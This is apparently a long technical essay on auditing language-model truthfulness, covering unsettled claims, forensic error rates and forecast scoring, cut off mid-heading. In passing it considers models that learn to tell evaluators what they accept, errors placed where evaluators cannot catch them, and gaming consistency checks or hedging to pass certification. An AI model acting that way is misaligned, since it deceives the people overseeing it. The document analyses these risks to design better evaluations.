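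FAITH trains a model on questions with short reference answers, and afterwards the model tended to reply to everything in about a word. On 248 factual requests, VeriScore extracted an average of 0.1 claims per answer, compared with 29.4 for the untrained model. VeriScore averages precision across answers and counts an answer with no claims as zero, so FAITH scored 0.101 and the untrained model 0.618. When the researchers left out the answers with no claims, FAITH scored 0.781, higher than any of the other methods had scored on these requests. The two FAITH scores imply that only about 13% of its answers, or 32 of the 248, yielded any claims.

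A falsehood rate that pools claims across answers leaves out any answer in which the extractor found no claims, because that answer adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator. An auditor who pools claims would therefore see FAITH's flattering result and might not notice that it was based on 32 answers. A one-word reply to a question does assert something, but the extractor missed the assertion, so the reply had no effect on the score.

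Excluding refusals raises a similar problem. The KnowRL paper reports accuracy only on the questions the model attempted, which rose from 1.92% to 4.56% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of those questions and found a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But the refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

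The number of wrong answers also fell, from about 440 to 33, so the refusals had some benefit. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being misled would prefer the new model, though the old one would still suit someone who needs answers. Accuracy on attempted questions is a poor guide for either of them.

The counts are also unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran the scoring twice on the same answers, VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half. Two of the researchers independently checked 300 extracted claims, and both judged that 24 were not claims. The sample contained equal numbers from each combination of automatic labels, so this share is not an estimate for VeriScore's output as a whole. Elsewhere in the data, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles from a singer's biography and marked them as supported, so some items that cannot be true or false get past its filter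 and count as true.

When the two researchers in the same check agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had marked as supported, but only 65% of those it had marked as unsupported. VeriScore's unsupported share therefore probably overstates even the upper bound.

The score depends heavily on where the evaluator looks for evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographical claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for every method that produced long answers. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Most of the others had presumably moved from T to U, though the model's answers had not changed. A precision score counts this as lower accuracy. With bounds on the share of false claims, the lower bound would stay roughly the same and the upper bound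 would rise, correctly showing a loss of evidence.

Amatya and colleagues warn against using automatic scores like these on their own to certify that a system is reliable.

### The dispute over inconclusive firearms examinations

Forensic scientists have argued for years about an almost identical problem. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. They can report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. In a validation study, researchers give examiners items of known origin and count the mistakes. Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2021) observe in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* that most such studies have produced very small error rates. Those rates depend on how researchers treat inconclusive results.

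In the FBI study *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. The false-positive rate is the share of items from different guns that examiners wrongly declared a match. The first row below follows the study's own rule, and the other rows apply two alternatives to its counts.

| Treatment of inconclusive results | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
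|---|---|---|
| In the denominator, never errors | 20 / 2,842 = 0.70% | 26 / 2,835 = 0.92% |
| Left out | 20 / 981 = 2.0% | 26 / 1,401 = 1.9% |
| Counted as errors | 1,881 / 2,842 = 66% | 1,460 / 2,835 = 51% |

Monson and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that an examiner who reports an inconclusive result has not said whether the items match, and so cannot be wrong about it. Damage, dirt or corrosion can leave too few marks to justify a decision, and in their view examiners should admit this instead of guessing. They think that adding inconclusive results to false positives would combine a serious error with a harmless one and make the rate misleading.

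PCAST, a council of scientific advisers to the US president, recommended leaving inconclusive results out of the error rate given to a jury. Its 2016 report describes a hypothetical method that, in 1,000 tests, produces 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct answers. Dividing by all 1,000 tests gives an error rate of 1%, although every definite answer was wrong. PCAST reasoned that the evidence used against a defendant normally comes from a conclusive examination, so the jury needs the error rate for conclusive examinations.

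The choice affected the false-positive rate given for an earlier study of 218 examiners. The study reported 1.0%, but PCAST gave the rate as 1 in 66, or 1.5%, in a passage that Forensic Resources reproduces.

Leaving out inconclusive results can make accuracy look much higher. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons. For cartridge cases from different guns, 99.1% of definite decisions were correct, but the figure fell to 63.5% when inconclusive results were included in the denominator. Leaving them out also changes the mix of cases, because examiners gave an inconclusive result for 35.9% of the pairs from different guns but only 6.5% of the pairs from the same gun. In the FBI study, the corresponding figures for bullets were 65% and 20%.

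Firearms researchers know the right answer even when the examiner does not, so they can check whether undecided cases resemble decided ones. In both studies, the undecided cases were different. An evaluator of a language model usually cannot check this, so dropping U means assuming a resemblance that has not been tested.

Critics add that examiners differ in how readily they declare a result inconclusive. *A call for open science in forensics* notes that well over 40% of the FBI study's comparisons were inconclusive, and argues that each examiner's threshold directly affects measured accuracy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* argues that every answer on a proficiency test must be scored. In the test it discusses, almost half the responses were inconclusive. A committee of the examiners' professional association had said that some inconclusive results are inappropriate,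 but had not explained how to identify them.

One proposal is to let a panel of experts decide whether the evidence justified a definite answer. Monson and colleagues cite a study of palm prints with 45 instances in which an examiner declared a match but the consensus was that there was none. The consensus was wrong in 36 of them. A panel that decides which of a model's claims are settled could go wrong in the same way.

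Researchers still disagree about how to count inconclusive forensic results. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) describes one camp that treats them as potential errors and another that would ignore them. In *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) separate two things that a single error rate combines, which are whether the analyst followed the method and how well the method distinguishes matches from non-matches. NIST, the US standards institute where they work, says they want analysts to report both alongside each result. An auditor of a language model could likewise report whether the evaluators followed the search procedure before calling a claim unsettled and, separately, how many claims that procedure settles.

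PCAST's argument only partly applies to language models. A jury rarely convicts on an inconclusive comparison, but a user reads a model's unsettled claims along with the rest and may act on them, which is a reason to keep U visible. A refusal is closer to an inconclusive examination, because it gives the user no claim about the subject to rely on. It makes sense to leave refusals out of a falsehood rate, as long as the auditor reports how many there were.

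### Arguments for exclusion

Exclusion produces a single score, which is easy to write into a contract and compare from year to year. It also avoids penalising a model for true claims that nobody can document. If an auditor counted every unsettled claim as false, a model could improve its score by refusing to discuss obscure subjects, even those it could describe accurately.

Excluding value judgments also has a political argument in its favor. The risk of political capture that Evans and colleagues raised is greatest where people disagree about values. A certifier that excludes value judgments never has to decide whether cutting emissions matters more than saving money.

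Classification does not require such a ruling, however. The evaluator only has to recognise the sentence as a value judgment and add one to E. Even this can be contentious, since "the policy was harmful" may express disapproval or report measurable damage. But an evaluator who excludes value judgments has to make the same decision, and outsiders cannot see that decision in the published rate. Another objection is that the categories are unreliable because annotators disagree about where they begin and end, but those disagreements also affect an exclusion-based rate by changing its denominator.

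Guyll and colleagues give a better reason for exclusion. If one study used much harder material than another, leaving out inconclusive results can make comparisons between their examiners fairer. An auditor might similarly want to compare two models that answered questions of unequal obscurity. That comparison is fair only if the remaining claims are similarly difficult, and leaving out U does not guarantee this.

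### Arguments for classification

The most obvious advantage of classification is coverage. In JSFactCheckBench, dropping U and E leaves 38.4% of the claims out of the score, and a reader who sees only the resulting 21.2% can't tell that they were excluded. With the four counts, the reader could calculate every rate in the first table, which is why Guyll and colleagues recommend publishing the full counts.

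Guyll and colleagues also show how exclusion can hide a difference in performance. When examiners made definite decisions about cartridge cases from the same gun, their accuracy was 99.8% and 100% for the two pistol models tested. When the researchers included inconclusive results, the share of correct identifications was 87.4% for one pistol and 99.3% for the other. The first pistol leaves fewer marks, which made the task harder, and examiners more often declined to decide.

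A language model's answers can change in a similar way between versions. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 statements from each of two versions of a model:

| | T | F | U | E | F / (T + F) | Unscored share | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 880 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 2.2% | 10% | 2.1% to 7.4% |
| New version | 690 | 10 | 150 | 150 | 1.4% | 30% | 1.2% to 18.8% |

With U and E excluded, the new version looks about a third better, but the four counts show that it also makes three times as many unscored statements. The model may have become more careful and replaced false claims with sensible advice, or it may now make its errors where the evaluator cannot catch them, whether by accident or because its developer trained it to. The counts do not show which happened, so the auditor should read a sample of the statements in U and E before accepting the improvement.

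Classifying statements takes little more work than excluding them, because an evaluator usually learns that a claim is unsettled only after searching for evidence. JSFactCheckBench paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators, and exclusion would not have saved much of that money.

The more serious objection is that publishing several numbers lets a developer choose which to advertise. From the JSFactCheckBench counts, a developer could truthfully quote 13.1% and a critic 46.5%. A certifier can prevent this by naming the headline rate in the estimand and requiring anyone who quotes it to also give the unscored share.

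## Factual claims that no available source can settle

A count of unsettled claims is of little use to readers unless they also know why the claims are unsettled. The evaluator's search may have missed the right page, or nobody may know the answer. Auditors also need a rule for what to conclude when a search finds nothing, and current systems use opposite rules.

### Why claims stay unsettled

When a claim cannot be settled, the easiest cause to fix is a failed search. Song and colleagues' annotators saw only the titles and short excerpts in Google's search results. They could not confirm a claim about "Google Angular", a programming framework, because no excerpt showed that Google maintains it, although a notice at the bottom of one of the pages did.

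In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the search tool affects the checking of claims. They split answers to medical questions into claims and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 check each one against ten passages from a collection of 30.3 million. When a retriever trained on medical text chose the passages, GPT-5.4 found no evidence either way for 26% of the claims. With a newer general-purpose retriever and the same claims and collection, that figure fell to 8%. The share of claims supported rose from 65% to 78%, and the share refuted from 5% to 7%.

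These figures also give a hint about how often unsettled claims are false. If the better retriever settled more claims without changing any earlier verdicts, about 14% of the newly settled claims were refuted, compared with 7% of those settled at first. On that assumption, GPT-5.4 judged claims false about twice as often when evidence on them was harder to find.

Better searching does not help with a vague claim, because the evaluator would first have to find out which person or event the model meant. Song and colleagues' examples include "Martha had passed away", with no indication of which Martha, and a claim that archaeologists found Roman weapons near the Colosseum one sweltering summer afternoon, with no year given.

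No available source can settle statement (g) in the heat-pump answer, that the previous owner never serviced the boiler, because the facts are private. The auditor can still check whether the model had any basis for the statement. If the user never mentioned the boiler's history and the model had no records of it, the statement was a guess, even if it is true.

In other cases the sources exist but conflict. This was rare in Song and colleagues' study (7 of 320 claims). It was somewhat more common among Huang and colleagues' medical claims. GPT-5.4 labeled 4% to 7% of them as having conflicting evidence, depending on the retriever. An evaluator can sometimes resolve a conflict by giving more weight to the larger trial or the newer guideline.

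On some questions, even experts who have weighed all the evidence disagree. Evans and colleagues give the examples of how common life is in the observable universe and how minimum wages affect employment. Different people can confidently hold contradictory answers without making an obvious mistake.

Finally, the evidence may be adequate but too difficult for the evaluator to use. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours. An evaluator may have to check it against a passage that gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The two agree for someone weighing 60 kg, whose dose would be 300 to 600 mg, but the evaluator has to do the conversion and know whether the passage applies to adults. Other claims need a specialist to check them. An example from Song and colleagues' data is the claim that Japanese people had seen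 stuffed tigers before the Meiji era began in 1868.

Forecasts are also unsettled when a model makes them, but time will settle most of those.

### What "unsupported" means in VeriScore

Of the 320 claims in Song and colleagues' study, 135 were inconclusive. For 128 of these, the search results neither supported nor contradicted at least one part of the claim. For the other 7, the evidence conflicted. The three annotators gave the same label to 82% of the 50 claims they all checked, so careless labelling does not explain the high number of inconclusive claims.

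VeriScore calls these claims "unsupported", along with the few that the evidence contradicted. A reader who takes "unsupported" to mean "false" would be misled, because the annotators found evidence against only 9 of the 144 claims in the merged category. Merging them also hides differences between models, since a model that made 144 errors would get the same precision score as one that made 9 errors and 135 statements too obscure to check.

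Song and colleagues then took 15 of the inconclusive claims, read the full web pages and searched for more evidence. Two claims were too vague to check. They confirmed the claim about Angular and found weak evidence against the claim that the chemical reactions in a battery slow down as it discharges. They could not settle the other 11.

Fifteen claims are too few to show how many of the 135 were false, but they suggest that more searching would have settled only a minority. In Huang and colleagues' study, a better retriever settled most of the open claims. The kinds of claims may explain the difference. Medical claims often have a directly relevant study somewhere in the collection. Song and colleagues' claims included broad statements, such as that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge, which an evaluator would have to infer from many documents.

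### When a search finds nothing

In *LLMPEDIA*, a failed search never counts against a claim. The judge, a small OpenAI model, may answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. For example, a claim that a school was founded in 1920 is refuted if the evidence gives 1850, but the verdict is "insufficient" if the evidence gives only the school's location. A program also looks for refutations whose explanations contain phrases such as "does not mention" and changes them to "insufficient", which it did for 2.3% of refutations.

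This rule protects true claims that nobody has documented, but it also leaves most made-up claims unpenalized. If a model makes up a prize for a minor chemist, an encyclopedia is unlikely to say that the chemist never won it. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, *LLMPEDIA* reports that 68.4% of gpt-5-mini's claims were true, 1.2% were false and 30.5% were unverifiable. Assuming the judge made no mistakes, the actual error rate is at least 1.2%, because that figure includes only the errors that Wikipedia contradicts.

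*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule, counting a claim as refuted if a search finds no support for it. Its system, ProClaim, checks whether the scientific literature has established a claim, for example that one protein activates another. A system can also answer "uncertain", which counts as an abstention. If an auditor counted unsupported claims in gpt-5-mini's articles as refuted and allowed no abstentions, the falsehood rate would rise from 1.2% to nearly 32%.

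A poor search can make true claims look false. One part of Ai and colleagues' test set has 85 claims about excited states of atomic nuclei, of which 77 are true. Given the top five abstracts for each claim, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, gave the right verdict on 18% and abstained on 2%, which leaves about 68 wrong verdicts. Only 8 of the claims are false, so the model must have rejected at least 60 true ones.

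ProClaim searches in up to four rounds and uses a separate judge to decide when it has enough evidence. It judged 52% of the same claims correctly and about 12% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. These claims are harder than most because the researchers had removed true ones that a small model could reliably answer without searching. Even so, the comparison shows how much the burden-of-proof rule depends on a thorough search.

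The better rule depends on how likely a source would be to mention the claim if it were true. Suppose a claim has a probability p of being true before the search, the source mentions true claims of this kind with probability m, and it never supports false ones. If the source does not mention the claim, then:

probability that the claim is true = p(1 − m) / (1 − pm)

Suppose a claim is initially 90% likely to be true. If it is missing from a short biography that mentions only 30% of such facts, the probability falls slightly, to 86%. If it is missing from an official register that lists 99% of them, the probability falls to 8%. *LLMPEDIA*'s rule suits the biography, and ProClaim's suits the register. An auditor could therefore list in advance the sources it considers complete, and treat a missing entry as a refutation only for those.

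Huang and colleagues' results show the trade-off. They compared GPT-5.4's verdicts with errors that clinicians had flagged in the same answers. In a subset that clinicians had double-checked, counting only "refuted" verdicts as errors caught 26% of the flagged errors, and clinicians agreed with 56% of the claims counted as errors. Also counting claims with no evidence or conflicting evidence caught 56% of the flagged errors, but agreement fell to 47%.

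The trade-off looks worse on the full dataset of 540 answers. There, the same change raised the share of errors caught from 17% to 45%, but the reported scores imply that only about 3% of the alarms were correct, down from about 6%. Some of the alarms counted as false may point to real errors that the clinicians missed, but a certifier could not fail a model on them without checking further.

### Penalising overconfidence

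Neither rule works well for the minimum wage, where there is plenty of evidence but no agreed answer. For questions that evaluators do not know how to settle, Evans and colleagues suggest judging a statement by its confidence. A model that flatly asserts that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment would be negligent. It would pass if it said that minimum wages do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, and added that many people interpret the evidence differently. An equally cautious statement of the opposite view would also pass.

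Being unconfident is different from giving a probability. Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that says it has considered all the relevant evidence and that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. This statement is very confident because it implies that there is little point in looking further. An unconfident statement encourages the listener to consult other sources.

The same approach lets an auditor judge statement (g) without the service record. Stating as fact that nobody had serviced the boiler was overconfident, because the model had no grounds for certainty. In an audit, (g) still belongs among the unsettled claims, because nobody has shown it to be false. The auditor could separately report the share of unsettled claims that are overconfident.

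Evans and colleagues would also let a model disagree with a settled answer if it does so cautiously. It could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They argue that a consensus is sometimes wrong, and that people need to hear alternatives to find that out.

They worry that models will surround every statement with caveats, which users will ignore as they ignore terms of service. But they expect users to prefer systems that hedge less, which would give developers a reason to build such systems. This is plausible for an ordinary product, but a developer who needs to pass a certification audit has a reason to hedge everything, because under the rule, lowering the confidence of a statement can only make it safer.

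An auditor can detect indiscriminate hedging by checking how often the model hedges on questions with known answers. If it says that Paris "seems to be" the capital of France, users can't take its caution about the minimum wage as a sign that the evidence there is uncertain.

A skilled deceiver could also mislead people without ever sounding certain. Evans and colleagues suggest requiring a system that contradicts the consensus to state what the consensus is. This would help someone who is being told that the Earth is flat, but it would do less for someone asking about the minimum wage, because there is no consensus to report and the model can still choose which studies to mention.

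One proposed remedy for one-sided evidence is for users to ask the system more questions. They could ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind, or whether a particular firm of auditors would consider the conversation misleading. If the firm has published enough past rulings, the answer about its opinion can be checked even when the answer to the original question cannot. This protects only users who think to ask such questions.

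### Disagreement about which questions are open

The overconfidence rule requires evaluators to decide which questions are open, which people also disagree about. Evans and colleagues treat a question as settled if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly, even if doing so takes years of training. On this definition, public dispute alone does not make a question open. Powerful interests care about the answer in both of their examples, but the evidence is ambiguous on the minimum wage and clear on evolution versus intelligent design.

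A critic can reply that this only replaces one argument with another, about who has investigated thoroughly. Someone who rejects the consensus on a vaccine may say that the field drives out dissenters. The reply has some force, but evaluators can often find out what experts think more easily than they can answer the question itself. For example, an evaluator who cannot determine the effect of minimum wages can still look up surveys of economists. This is harder for a recent event that few people have studied, or in a field where most experts have a financial interest in the answer.

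Evaluators will sometimes misclassify a question as settled or open. If they treat a settled question as open, they will penalise a model for plainly stating a truth, such as that birds evolved from dinosaurs. If they treat an open question as settled, they will penalise confident statements of one view and accept equally confident statements of the other. In both cases, a cautious statement of either view still passes, so the overconfidence rule limits the damage.

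Evaluators can make mistakes when they decide which questions are open, and political pressure could influence their decisions. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to hear evidence from the developer, explain their decisions in detail, mark many of them as provisional and, where feasible, reverse a penalty if the statement turns out to be true. A certifier could also publish its list of open questions and show whether reclassifying the doubtful ones would change the result.

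### Systems that know more than their evaluators

The rules so far work best when evaluators understand a subject at least as well as the model does. Suppose a model has read thousands of papers and concludes that two common drugs are dangerous together, and no evaluator can confirm or rule this out. According to Evans and colleagues, penalising claims that evaluators cannot check deprives users of any knowledge the model has beyond the evaluators' own, while accepting such claims lets the model lie freely.

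In 2021 they did not consider this a current problem, because a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions. That is no longer a safe assumption. They also pointed out that people can sometimes check an answer they could not have found themselves, and this point has held up better. Scientists can test a protein structure predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold in a laboratory, and people can compare two chess moves by having strong programs play on from each. The dilemma is most serious for claims that have no such test, or only one that is too slow or dangerous to run, as with the two drugs.

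One possible solution is to certify how a system was trained instead of checking its individual statements. The simplest version relies on a model trained to answer truthfully where people can check also being truthful where they cannot. Evans and colleagues consider it very unclear whether it would be. A model could instead learn to say whatever evaluators will accept, and it would give the same answers as a truthful model on every question they can check.

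They also suggest using trusted AI systems to evaluate untrusted ones. Huang and colleagues found a limit to this approach when the evaluator only compares claims with retrieved text. They tested six models as checkers on the double-checked medical answers, counting only "refuted" verdicts as errors. The best, Mistral Small 3, an open model from early 2025, caught 35% of the errors that clinicians had flagged, and GPT-5.4 caught 26%. More capable models, more reasoning and medical training did not solve the problem. Even a highly capable evaluator that relies on published text will struggle with a claim that goes beyond what anyone has published.

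Evaluators could also apply the overconfidence rule and accept the warning about the two drugs if the model says that nobody has been able to confirm it. Users would then at least get the warning. But a model could give the same cautious warning whether it had discovered a real interaction or invented one, and neither the user nor the evaluator could tell which.

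## Predictions and conditional forecasts

A certifier usually has to assess a forecast before its outcome is known. Statement (c) in the heat-pump answer, "Electricity will be cheaper next winter", can be true or false once someone defines "cheaper", but it is still unsettled on the day of the audit.

Philosophers disagree about whether a statement about the future is already true or false. Aristotle's example was a sea battle that may or may not take place tomorrow. If it is already true that the battle will happen, it seems that nobody can prevent it. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by denying that the statement is true or false yet. Others reply that a statement about tomorrow can be true today without anything forcing the event to happen. A certifier doesn't need to take sides, because on either view there is no outcome yet to compare the statement with.

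Even a known outcome is weak evidence of whether a single forecast was good. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, since it gave a 30% chance of a dry day. Someone who predicted rain without looking at any data would be right if it rained. The negligence standard therefore depends on the information available when the forecast was made. Evans and colleagues would also hold developers and owners responsible for information they should reasonably have given the system.

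### Waiting for the outcome

The most direct way to score a model's forecasts is to record them and wait for the outcomes. ForecastBench, a public benchmark, does this with questions taken from prediction platforms or generated from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after submission. A preliminary ranking, based only on the data questions, appears after about ten days.

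A certifier could wait 50 days to check a forecast, but a user planning a pension may ask about 2045. The developer will probably have replaced the model long before then, so the result would come too late to help anyone decide whether to use it.

Backtesting avoids the wait for outcomes by asking the model about events that have already happened but that it should not know about. The danger is leakage, where the model gets the outcome from its training data or from a web page published after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, gives leakage as one reason to doubt claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on backtests.

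Training dates can also distort a comparison between models. As Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a stronger model may score worse than a weaker one simply because its training data ends earlier. Some new kinds of question also have few or no suitable past cases. Before 2020, for example, an evaluator would have found few for testing pandemic forecasts.

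### Comparing the forecast with a reference

An evaluator can provisionally judge a prediction on the day it is made by making a separate forecast from the same information. In Evans and colleagues' weather example, it rains in a town on 30% of June days, and a model gives a 90% chance of rain for a particular day next June. There should be a reason for the model's forecast to be so far above the 30% base rate.

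Evans and colleagues add a rule for when evaluators can also compare a model with benchmark AI systems. A probability between the evaluators' estimate and the benchmark's is not negligent, because it is closer to the evaluators' estimate than the benchmark's was. For example, if the evaluators estimate 30% and the benchmark gives 50%, a model that gives 40% is not negligent. They also suggest using a subsidised prediction market as a shared reference, so that evaluators would reconsider earlier verdicts when its prices change.

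This works best when the reference is better than the model, and evaluators can no longer assume that it is. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction platforms, which no system had done before.

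The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that steadily improving systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time.

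A contest between bots and current human forecasters also found little difference. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

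The strongest entries are built for forecasting and often use search tools and combine several models, so a chatbot's passing remark about electricity prices may be much less reliable. A reference forecast can still expose a gross error in such a remark. But if the reference is 60% and a strong system gives 70%, the evaluator has no good reason to assume the system's forecast is the less accurate one.

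### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score is the usual measure of forecasts once their outcomes are known. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average of (o − q)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event occurs and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

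The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by stating the probability it actually believes. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q. Its expected loss is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the squared difference is zero only when q = p. A forecaster who overstates or understates their confidence therefore has a higher expected loss.

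Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property, though it looks just as reasonable. The table shows the expected loss under each rule for a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier loss | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

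Under the plain-distance rule, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. A falsehood rate has a similar fault if an auditor waits for the outcome and marks each forecast true or false. "It will probably rain" and "It will certainly rain" would both count as false on a dry day, so the model would gain nothing by saying "probably".

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but it doesn't make those beliefs well informed. A score may also be low because the questions are easy. If only 5% of the events in a test occur, a forecaster who answers 5% every time scores about 0.048 without reading the questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with the base rate for its group of questions, to see whether the model improves on a forecast that ignores the questions' content.

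The Brier skill score expresses such a comparison as a percentage:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) measured skill against an external reference forecast on 4,974 questions. The best language model working alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, where lower is better and constant guesses of 50% score 0.25. The reference scored 0.0757 on the same questions, so the model's skill was −25%. The models' forecasts still contained information that the reference lacked, since one method of combining them with the reference improved on its score by 3.35%.

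### Testing calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. An auditor can therefore assess forecasts as a group even when no single outcome could show that a probability was wrong. If only half of a model's 70% forecasts come true over a long run, the model is overconfident.

The run of forecasts has to be long because chance alone produces large deviations. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 100 independent forecasts at 70% would usually see between 61 and 79 come true. Forecasts that all depend on the price of gas are not independent, so an auditor would need many more of them.

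Calibration also differs from knowledge. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. One forecaster says 30% every morning. Another says 90% on a quarter of mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains exactly as often as each forecast states. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. The second also has a better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.21, where lower is better.

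Liu and Wang's results suggest caution in assuming that a model's calibration on present facts, which an evaluator can check at once, will hold for forecasts. They trained a model to attach a confidence to each claim in a long answer and measured its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The error fell from 0.162 to 0.136 on FactBench's questions but rose from 0.124 to 0.189 on biographies, although the share of correct claims in the biographies increased from 45.7% to 65.9%. If calibration varies this much between two sets of checkable claims, good calibration on facts is weak evidence of good calibration on predictions.

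Liu and Wang also found that using a single reward for accuracy and calibration led the model to express high confidence in everything it said, so they had to train the two separately.

### Checking forecasts against each other

An evaluator can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other even when the outcomes won't be known in time. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the evaluator cannot tell which.

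The same reasoning applies to energy prices. Suppose a model gives these three probabilities:

- Gas prices will fall: 50%.
- Electricity will be cheaper if gas prices fall: 80%.
- Gas prices will fall and electricity will be cheaper: 25%.

The first two imply 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% for the third, so the three cannot all be right. The evaluator can see this without waiting for winter or knowing anything about energy markets.

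Paleka and colleagues measure an inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could sell the model a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a profit of at least 20 cents whoever wins. The published measure uses a more elaborate betting market, in which the same gap in probability counts for more near 0% or 100%.

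Early models often failed such checks. Fluri and colleagues gave two OpenAI models 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. GPT-4's answers were strongly inconsistent on 11% of the pairs that asked about an event and its opposite, and on 59% of the sets that tested Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. In the later study by Paleka and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini gave clearly inconsistent probabilities for 58% of the pairs about an event and its opposite that were based on questions from prediction platforms.

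These rates are out of date. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that AI forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. This is an observation by an experienced forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, and it covers only the simplest check, so a certifier would still want to run the harder ones on the model under audit.

Consistency is some evidence of accuracy, but its strength depends on the check. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of the rule in the gas example had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on prediction-platform questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The sample of forecasters was small, and part of the relationship arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and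 more accurate.

A developer could also train a model to pass consistency checks without making it a better forecaster. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's probabilities until they agreed better with each other. The model became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its accuracy nor its results on other checks reliably improved. A model that always answers 50% passes several checks, including the one on opposites, but fails the gas example because 0.5 × 0.5 is 25%, not 50%. A varied and unpredictable set of checks is therefore harder to game.

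A certifier can therefore use a serious inconsistency as evidence against a model, but consistent answers are only weak evidence in its favour. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks, built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, to find out how well the method works over longer periods.

### Flat predictions and vague horizons

Most of these methods need a probability, and statement (c) doesn't include one. An auditor could later ask the model how likely electricity prices are to fall, but the user never saw that estimate. Even if the model answers "60%", it still told the user without qualification that prices will fall.

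Scoring what the user read is fairer. The auditor could decide in advance that a plain "will" counts as 95%, ideally after testing how readers understand such sentences. If the best reference forecast is 55%, the expected Brier loss of the "will" statement is (0.95 − 0.55)² + 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.41, compared with about 0.25 for stating 55%. The auditor can report this overconfidence immediately, but (c) stays among the unsettled claims until the winter is over.

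Vague timing is harder to repair. No one can refute "Electricity will get cheaper eventually", because its defender can always ask for more time. Paleka and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each question a resolution date and detailed criteria for deciding the answer, and they discard questions whose criteria are unclear. For (c), the criteria would specify a tariff, a region and the months to compare.

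A chatbot's answer rarely includes such criteria, so the auditor has to write them. If several readings are plausible, the auditor can weight them by how readers would understand the statement, as with "biggest mountain". The auditor should do this before the outcome is known, because afterwards it would be easy to favour the reading that came true. If no reading implies a date, the statement can never be scored, and the auditor can only judge whether it was too confident.

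### Conditions that never occur

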